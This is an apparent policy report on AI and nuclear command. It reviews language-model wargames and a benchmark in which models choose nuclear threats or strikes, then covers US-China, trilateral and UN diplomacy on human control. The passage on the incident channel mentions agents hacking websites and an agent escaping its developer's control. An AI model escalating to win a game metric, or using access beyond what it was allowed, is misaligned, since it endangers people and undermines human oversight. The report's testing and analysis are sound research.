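The scenarios could instead explain the change in the models' behaviour, because the games with deadlines used different ones from the open-ended games. In one deadline scenario, the models read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy meant to overthrow the government. The open-ended scenarios were about keeping allies and managing a shift in power. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

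Two details support Payne. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in both of its deadline games over mineral deposits, a scenario that mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival. Payne also says that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when no deadline was enforced. A proper test would run each scenario many times with and without a deadline.

A deadline in these games is the last turn, and the model had as long to write its answer on turn 15 as on turn 1. The model was therefore never short of time in the way a president with seven minutes to decide would be. But a request for advice during a missile alarm would also contain a deadline, and a model that seemed cautious in ordinary planning might be less cautious then.

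### One question at a time

The largest study so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests models with single questions instead of a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a model-testing company that announced the results in December. They wrote 151 scenarios and turned them into 9,514 prompts by varying which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

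Half of the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option varied with the model and the prompt:

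| What the researchers varied | Share choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
|---|---|
| The model | From 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) |
| The country being advised | From about 10% (United States) to 31% (North Korea) |
| Added sentences saying that survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike | Changed by −1.3 points (Llama) to +8.3 points (DeepSeek) |
| Nothing: the same prompt five times | Answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options for 24% of prompts |

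The last row may matter most when models are used for advice. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts, so an officer who asked a model once would not know that it might have answered differently a minute later. A consistent model is not necessarily cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent in these crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games, at least 40% of all choices were at the nuclear level, compared with 8% to 23% of answers in the benchmark. The options were different, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the gap may be partly because a single benchmark question has no opponent who keeps escalating and no territory to lose.

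Some of the differences between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies. Pakistan, which came second to North Korea at 20%, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), however, describes earlier foreign-policy tests in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Jensen and colleagues cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

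Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to people, so it is unknown whether human experts would choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more or less often than the models did. The answer choices also left out common moves such as consulting allies or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the crisis questions, models picked it 19% of the time.

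### The rules or the model?

The rules of Payne's simulation reward escalation. The more forceful side gains territory, so a model that makes a concession usually loses territory. The rules also give models a reason to cross the nuclear threshold, because a threat against cities counts for much less until one side has used a nuclear weapon, after which it counts in full.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that rules like these cause most of the escalation. The two analysts, from the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. In the first version, the models avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this. The models used nuclear weapons only after League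 and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

The researchers ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the free choice of moves or the lack of a set goal kept the peace. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying each factor separately. This would cost little and do more to settle the question than another tournament.

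In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

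Payne answers a related objection, that his Cold War setting led the models to act out what they had read. He points out that the same prompts produced very different behaviour. GPT-5.2, for example, played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the rules may still have pushed all of them towards escalation, as League and Dawson's result suggests.

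The models may also have treated the crisis as a game to win. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)" shortly before it chose a series of nuclear strikes. A real leader has no such metric, but people in wargames also know that they are playing, and League and Dawson think this makes them more inclined to act than they would be in reality. Panda and Reddie, however, think games between models can teach researchers about models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

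### From the game to the briefing room

Payne's games did test one task that Peters has in mind for AI, forecasting what an adversary will do. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. This measure is lenient, because the 11 non-nuclear forms of pressure all lie between 3 and 100 on the scale, so a forecast of one often counts as correct when the opponent chooses another. Serious mistakes are more relevant to a president, and in 6% to 11% of forecasts the opponent's action was at least 200 points higher than the model had expected. In one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort on the turn when GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes. The models were also predicting other models, which may be easier or harder than predicting a human leader.

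There is no public evidence that any state uses a language model to advise on a nuclear launch. According to Jacobs, Tong Zhao of Princeton University told reporters that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it was uncertain how far they had brought it into real military decisions. Payne accepts that nobody proposes to let these models make nuclear decisions. He argues that the tests matter because armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and might come to use it to choose targets or judge how a crisis will escalate. Jensen and colleagues add that the models they tested could behave differently from one that armed forces had set up with their own instructions and documents, which would need its own tests.

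Developers have since replaced the models in Payne's study, as he expected, so his figures are a poor guide to how current models behave. Even the benchmark results describe only the versions tested. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts so that others can test newer models in the same way.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military plans or crisis decisions unless its users can show, with evidence others can audit, that it is safe to rely on. The dangers it describes include "decision laundering" and a model acting as both player and referee, so that its output determines both what a side attempts and what happens as a result. The paper still supports using such games as stress tests. That seems the right use, because a game can reveal a model's failures, but a good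 result cannot show that the model is safe. For example, GPT-5.2 looked restrained in the open-ended games, and a tester who ran only those would have missed what it did in other games as the last turn approached.

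## Talks among the nuclear-armed states

A government can test its own AI models in simulated crises, but not the ones a rival's armed forces use. It knows about those only through spying and what the rival chooses to reveal. The nuclear-armed states have told one another little so far. In 2024 the United States and China each published the same sentence on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two countries agreed on a channel for urgent AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their leaders had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, but no written statement from the leaders' meeting includes this.

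To judge what such talks have achieved, it helps to ask whether the states have a common text, agree on what its words mean, and have a working emergency channel, and whether any of them has changed what its forces do.

### The sentence from Lima

The US commission that recommended a pledge of human control in 2021 also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and China, according to the Arms Control Association. Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House, where he suggested such a pledge in mid-2021. He told ChinaTalk that Defense Department officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. He said the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because the officials had more pressing things to argue about.

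Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, said on the same podcast that the United States then spent a couple of years seeking a similar statement from China. During that time the two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

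Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Afterwards, each government included the sentence on human control in its readout, its own summary of the meeting. Vaddi counts getting "the same sentence on two readouts" as a win in US-Chinese arms control diplomacy, but adds, "I wouldn't call it an agreement." Neither state signed anything, and neither has to tell the other how it applies the sentence.

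Vaddi described the Lima text as much simpler and less expansive than the American pledge. It leaves out the steps that inform and carry out a decision, which may be why China accepted it. McGuire said China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. China also gave up little by agreeing, because it stores most of its warheads away from their launchers and so had no use for a machine that could fire within minutes. It would give up more if it had adopted launch on warning.

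### From Beijing to Washington

Little further cooperation followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

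The leaders also promised a relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control, the phrase usually describes a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that the governments meant different things by it. Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine. The two governments could also interpret "human control" differently, since the Lima readouts did not define that term either.

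Reuters reported in July that US and Chinese officials planned to hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to the United States. The talks would be the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Xi made a three-day visit to Washington in late September and met Trump at the White House on 24 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced two results:

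- a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November
- a channel between the two governments for incidents involving AI.

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said Xi had also agreed to the new term. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's readout as less specific about the talks. According to the readout, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse.

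The September fact sheet had already announced the dialogue, and the word "next" suggests that officials had met at least once by then. Some reports in November still presented it as new, including Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent gave more detail about the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the subject of the Lima sentence, but Bessent was talking about AI in general, not nuclear command.

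### A channel for AI incidents

The two governments were supposed to settle the details of the incident channel in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met again on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Before the meeting, Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) described the plan as a "tech crisis hotline". On the day of the meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, and that its scope and operation were still unclear. That is a weaker commitment than the agreement to establish the channel described in the White House fact sheet.

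Progress on trade has been faster. The Board of Trade, which the leaders agreed in May to set up, held its first meeting by video on 13 November and was about to convene a working group on agriculture. The governments can evidently set up a joint body within six months when they want one, although tariffs are easier to discuss than failures in secret systems.

Nobody has said publicly what would count as an incident. One possibility is an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If American agents broke into a Chinese military network, Chinese officers might mistake it for the start of an attack. A quick call to explain that no one had ordered the break-in, followed by technical evidence, could prevent a dangerous reaction.

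A false missile warning would be a harder case. Suppose Chinese software reports American missiles that do not exist. A call to Washington would help only if someone who knew the facts answered within minutes and the Chinese believed the answer. They would have reason to doubt it, because a state that had launched an attack might deny it too. The message would also have to reach the people watching the radars, which Norway's notice did not do in 1995.

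For that kind of alarm, military communications matter more than a channel between AI officials. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But a crisis line may still go unused. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

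### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent announced the agreement on military AI on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, found that no written statement released after the talks included it. What the leaders agreed therefore has to be pieced together from different accounts:

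| Account | Wording | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, first half of his main statement | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision, large or small |
| Bessent, second half | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only |
| Bessent, later in the interview | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation |
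| Trump, at a press conference the same day | "joint guardrails" | Not specified |
| Chinese readout | AI should always remain under human control | AI in general |

Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) contains Bessent's main statement. Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) contains his later remark and Trump's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) provides the Chinese wording, and its account of the readout doesn't mention military or nuclear decisions. The specific claim about military action therefore rests on Bessent alone. He may well have described the conversation accurately, but Shenzhen achieved less than Lima by Vaddi's standard, which is that the same sentence appears in both readouts.

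None of these accounts mentions nuclear weapons specifically. A nuclear strike is a major military action, so on any ordinary reading Bessent's wording forbids AI from launching one by itself, but the Lima sentence already covered this.

The wording could cover conventional attacks, such as an AI-directed strike on another state's silos or warning radars, which the Lima sentence does not. Bessent's version would cover such a strike if both governments considered it "major". It is less clear whether the wording covers AI used for warning and advice. Software that rates an incoming attack as real is not taking a military action, though it may be making a "military decision".

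The word "involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who only watches an automated system and can stop it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

Bessent denied that such an agreement conflicts with the race to lead in AI. He said the United States must stay ahead, but that requiring major operations to be launched by a person had "nothing to do with competition". For nuclear weapons he is probably right, since the United States gains very little from removing the president from the decision. Speed matters more in conventional war, and a government that wants it has a motive to define "major" narrowly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its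 opponents. He warned that unless states define which decisions must be left to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations.

Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Russia is sending its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. As of 5 December the summit had not taken place, so there was no result on the channel or the missing text.

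### Three presidents in one room

Later on 19 November, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit among the leaders of the three countries. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that no one would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). None of the commitments that reporters listed from the declaration concerned AI.

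The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. All five nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022. The next month Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert as a warning to the West. That history is a reason not to expect much from a shared sentence on AI alone.

Xi made a more practical proposal for regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China's foreign minister said afterwards that the three would stay in contact at working level. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association had said before the meeting that it could at best start a process leading to sustained talks on reducing arsenals (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

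China has long refused to join three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. This objection has little force against talks on AI, because a false warning is dangerous whether a state has 600 warheads or 5,000, and a rule that people must check warnings would not require China to give up any warheads. If the promised dialogue on nuclear risks ever begins, AI might be one of the easier subjects to discuss, although all three states would still want to keep their warning systems secret.

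### The five nuclear-weapon states

Britain and France were not in Shenzhen, but they take part in the P5 process, where officials of the five nuclear-weapon states have met since 2009 to discuss their doctrines and ways to reduce nuclear risks. Much of the discussion is private.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions "among or between the major nuclear-armed states" on how to put human control of launch decisions into practice. The finding covers both the P5 process and bilateral talks. It does not rule out that the five P5 states discussed AI in general terms, or that they have taken up human control since.

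The association's collection of pledges contains no text on AI that all five states have adopted jointly. The closest is the 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France. France referred to that paper in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while the United States and Russia each used their own wording. The association describes Russia's approach to regulating military AI as generally unilateral, and it lists no US-Russian counterpart to the Lima sentence. The commission's 2021 advice to hold talks with both Russia and China has therefore had much less visible effect on the Russian side.

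The five have agreed on definitions before. In 2015 they published a glossary of nuclear terms, prepared by a working group that China led. A similar list for AI could start with "human control" and "decision to use". The work would be slow, and Russia objects to any discussion of degrees of human involvement, but no state would have to reveal how its warning system works.

### The record on four tests

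| Test | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A shared text | One sentence, shared by the United States and China since 2024 |
| Shared definitions | None published |
| A working channel | The United States and China have agreed on one for AI incidents, but have not shown that it works |
| A changed practice | No public evidence |

The US-China dialogue that began in 2026 makes the association's July finding only partly out of date. The two governments now have a forum where they could discuss how to apply human control to nuclear weapons, but they have not said publicly that they are doing so.

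Definitions may be the biggest gap, because even the shared sentence has no settled meaning. McGuire thinks a person must make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he said, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including some to use more nuclear weapons. Vaddi described a case in which a president approves one option from a war plan, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike the targets. He asked whether each weapon would need its own human decision. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. But if two former officials who dealt with this policy leave these questions open, Chinese officials could reasonably answer them differently without contradicting the sentence their president affirmed.

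The United States and China also define "autonomous", the key word in Bessent's account of Shenzhen, differently. The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even when an operator is watching and can stop it. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China used a much narrower definition, under which people have no control at any point in the task and cannot end it. A system with a human on the loop would therefore be autonomous only by the American definition. If each country applied its own definition, the Shenzhen agreement would forbid the United States to use such a system for a major military action but allow China to.

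The change of name from AI to SI, for "superintelligence", adds to the confusion because researchers usually reserve that word for a system far more capable than people. Bessent clearly means AI in general, but a lawyer could argue that "SI" in a later text does not cover the simple software that sorts radar tracks. Global Times still calls the technology "AI" in its English account of the Chinese readout.

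Observers can document, at most, that practice has stayed the same since Lima. Vaddi cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said in early 2026 that a human would stay in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that no one was considering giving that decision to AI. The United States already held this position before Lima. The Lima sentence may still be useful if it discourages either government from changing course later, but outsiders cannot observe a change that a government decided not to make.

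The United States is moving towards more autonomy in its conventional forces. On 30 September, days after Xi left Washington, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Neither the Lima sentence nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen forbids this. But as such a command handles more operations, it will matter more which of them the two governments count as major.

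## What the United Nations and other multilateral forums have agreed

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demands that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although seven have made some pledge of human control.

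States without nuclear weapons have had little more success elsewhere. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended in May without an agreed text. On 4 December the 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but those states had boycotted the meeting.

Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23 and submitted the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025), with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. The subject had been coming up more often in the First Committee, where the Assembly's members discuss disarmament. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* reported that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command. Mozambique, for example, warned that most of today's safeguards "predate the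 age of algorithmic warfare".

### What resolution 80/23 asks for

The requests and decisions are in four numbered paragraphs of the final text, UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025):

| Paragraph | What the Assembly asks for or decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI | Which steps people must control, and what counts as oversight |
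| 2 | Urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that people control any such systems containing AI, and that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Also urges them to tell relevant forums how they apply this | How detailed the policies must be. Informing the forums is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security" |
| 3 | Stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures | Which forum should do the work, and by when |
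| 4 | Puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026 | What the Assembly should do about it then |

Paragraph 1 also covers systems without AI. A fully automatic system that followed simple rules, like the one Belyakov wanted the Soviet leadership to consider in 1985, would violate it as clearly as one built on a trained model. The paragraph applies to whole systems, whereas the sentence from Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

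It is less clear whether paragraph 1 covers early warning, because only the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications includes monitoring infrastructure. China could therefore argue that the demand does not apply to a model that rates radar tracks, even though it would apply to the same model in the United States.

Paragraph 2 is the most demanding because a state would have to explain how it applies human control, for instance who checks a model's rating of an attack and whether that person can overrule it. But the Assembly only "urges" this, and it addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term that covers only five countries under the NPT. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say the request does not apply to them.

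The preamble, where a resolution sets out its reasons, quotes the Lima sentence and urges other states to make similar declarations. It also quotes the wider promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision. It attributes this promise only to Britain and France, although the United States made it with them in 2022.

The sixth paragraph of the preamble, about the technical limits of AI, is the weakest. It lists automation bias among the biases that affect "training data and algorithmic design", but automation bias affects the people who use a model's output. Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on this paragraph. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript of states' explanations, the Swiss delegate said that the paragraph's references to malfunction and intrusion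 seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI. This is fair, since the chip that caused the 1980 false alarm had nothing to do with AI. The delegate also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Whether an error could do so depends on how many people and other checks there are between the model and the weapons.

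### The votes

The First Committee approved the draft at the end of October 2025 by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the plenary a month later, three more states voted in favour and the Central African Republic joined the opponents. The other opponents were Argentina, Burundi and all the nuclear-armed states except China, India and Pakistan, which abstained.

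The Assembly adopted two other resolutions on military AI the same day. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results:

| Resolution | For, against, abstained | Nuclear-armed states against | Nuclear-armed states abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118, 9, 44 | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | China, India, Pakistan |
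| AI in the military domain | 167, 5, 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164, 6, 7 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | China |

Britain and France opposed only the nuclear text, so they do not seem to object to the Assembly discussing military AI in general. The United States opposed all three. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it had supported a similar resolution on AI in the military domain in 2024, but in 2025 said the new one risked "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Klare connects this with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The American statement was about the general resolution, but the same worry may have influenced the vote on the nuclear one.

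The general resolution led to an "informal exchange" on military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. States and non-governmental organisations took part in the meeting, the first of its kind under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Under its mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, a factual summary is to go to the First Committee. Resolution 80/23 did not set up any meeting.

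### Why the nuclear-armed states would not support it

The most common complaint was that the text described the risks of AI but not its benefits. In a joint explanation of their votes, France, Britain and the United States said they could not support a text that did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS, a think tank and graduate school in Singapore. China gave a similar reason for abstaining.

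India told the committee that AI could improve nuclear command and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". It also said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

The complaint describes the text accurately. The only benefits of AI that the text mentions are for disarmament, such as helping to verify that states have given up weapons. It doesn't mention that AI might filter out false alarms or detect a faulty sensor. But nothing in the four numbered paragraphs would stop a state from using AI for these purposes, as long as people kept control.

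The resolution's omission of AI's benefits also does not explain why three states voted against it, since others with the same complaint abstained. Switzerland voted in favour, although it too thought the text should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states also wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create about how states should behave. This is plausible, especially for the request to publish policies. A state that votes for that request invites others to ask for its own policy, and a detailed answer could reveal something about its command system.

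Russia objected that it was premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves, according to RSIS. Those states know more about their own systems, and an agreement without them would change little. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no such talks. If other countries had to wait for them, they might wait indefinitely, even though a false alarm that led to war would affect those countries too.

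Pakistan gave two reasons for abstaining, according to RSIS. It said the resolution left out risks from AI outside nuclear command systems, and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems and what they disclose about them. The first is a reason to widen the resolution, and resembles Shanahan's worry about intelligence tools and conventional sensors that shape what leaders believe. The second could be a reason to narrow it, because a state with a small arsenal may depend more on secrecy than the United States does.

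India also abstained because states lack a common understanding of the concepts involved. They do lack one for "human control", but paragraph 3 calls for states to develop it. India could have supported that paragraph while objecting to the rest.

Israel explained its votes on two other nuclear texts when the committee met on 3 November, but not its vote on this one. RSIS gives no reason for Israel's vote or North Korea's.

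### Mexico's answer and the supporters' complaints

UN rules do not allow sponsors to explain their votes on their own drafts, so Mexico made its case the day before the committee voted. Its delegate said the draft was the result of proposals from other delegations since July and told them, "This is your text" (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The delegate also stressed that the draft would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, and that avoiding the subject could lead to a catastrophe.

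Those assurances address objections about bureaucracy, but they also limit what the resolution can achieve. It puts the issue on the agenda for one more session, with no working group, dedicated meeting or deadline, though RSIS calls the resolution a "key platform" for continuing talks.

Some supporters thought Mexico had given up too much. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Egypt and Zimbabwe also objected to the word "possible" in the title because they consider the risks real. Switzerland wanted more detail on what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular and on how the follow-up work should proceed.

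These requests conflict. A precise list of steps that people must control would make the demand more useful, but would also give nuclear-armed states more to object to. A sentence on AI's benefits might win over Japan and India, but Egypt might see it as another concession. Britain, France and the United States might still not have voted for a text with such a sentence, since they may have had reasons beyond their joint complaint.

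Supporters also had to address the worry that a rule about human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look acceptable. The resolution does this by demanding human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase that appears in each of its first three numbered paragraphs. Zimbabwe still said that its vote was not a licence for anyone to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Iran, which also voted in favour, said that reducing risks could not replace disarmament.

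### The sentence from Seoul

Several of the states that did not support resolution 80/23 had already accepted a similar principle outside the UN. Governments have held summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Spain in 2026. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which includes a sentence on human control over informing and executing decisions about the use of nuclear weapons.

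The Seoul sentence covers warning and advice more clearly than the resolution does, because both are ways of "informing" a decision. The three Western powers are therefore unlikely to have voted against resolution 80/23 because it asked for too much human control. They had also written the key phrase in the Seoul text, in their joint paper of 2022. The resolution, by contrast, was led by countries without nuclear weapons and asked for published policies.

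Neither the Blueprint nor the resolution is binding. Three nuclear-weapon states support the Blueprint. The resolution has the support of 118 countries, but none of them would have to change anything to follow it.

### The 2026 NPT conference

In paragraph 3 of the resolution, the Assembly asked states to take up the subject at meetings held under relevant treaties. The obvious choice was the NPT review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. All five nuclear-weapon states are parties to the treaty, and an agreed outcome would have needed their consent, which the resolution did not have.

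After four weeks and many changes to the draft, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that the members could not agree and did not put the text to them for a decision, according to El Universal's *México lamenta falta de acuerdos en Conferencia sobre armas nucleares*. It was the third review conference in a row to fail, and by Mexico's count the treaty's members had gone 16 years without consensus.

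The reasons were not clear when the conference ended. One remaining dispute was over Iran. A late draft said only that Tehran must never develop nuclear weapons, and that paragraph was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for frustrating disarmament. Before the result, Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group had said the text was becoming disconnected from current conflicts and from the risk that more states would acquire nuclear weapons.

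None of these explanations involves AI. But at a conference that works by consensus, a dispute about Iran can block the whole document, including paragraphs that nobody opposes. States that want a common text on human control would therefore have a better chance if they negotiated it separately.

The conference prompted the United States, France and Russia to restate their policies, and each included a version of human control in its national report. Affirming the principle in a relevant forum is part of what paragraph 2 of resolution 80/23 asks for, although all three had voted against the resolution. None of them explained how its forces apply the principle. The American and French promises date from 2022, so the resolution probably had little to do with those promises.

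### The item's return in autumn 2026

The First Committee took up nuclear weapons again in October 2026. India said that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with*. It had said much the same when it abstained a year earlier. Ballawar (2026) argues in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that India and the resolution's supporters share the same basic belief about human judgment. If so, India might be one of the easier abstainers to win over, provided a new text mentioned benefits.

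Mexico was still promoting its initiative in November. Its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said the aim was to ensure that people always take part in any decision to use weapons of mass destruction and that AI never makes that decision, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026). That term includes chemical and biological weapons, which resolution 80/23 does not cover. But Velasco spoke only of the decision to use weapons, while the resolution covers the whole command system.

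Press accounts of the 2026 session leave unclear whether the committee voted on a new AI text, and so whether Mexico changed the wording to meet the objections raised in 2025. They show that the nuclear-armed states remained divided over disarmament in general. In late October the committee approved Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to seven, with 25 abstentions, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. China, Russia and North Korea voted against it, while the United States and France abstained. According to UA.News' *UN Committee Supports Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution*, the plenary would probably adopt it in early December.

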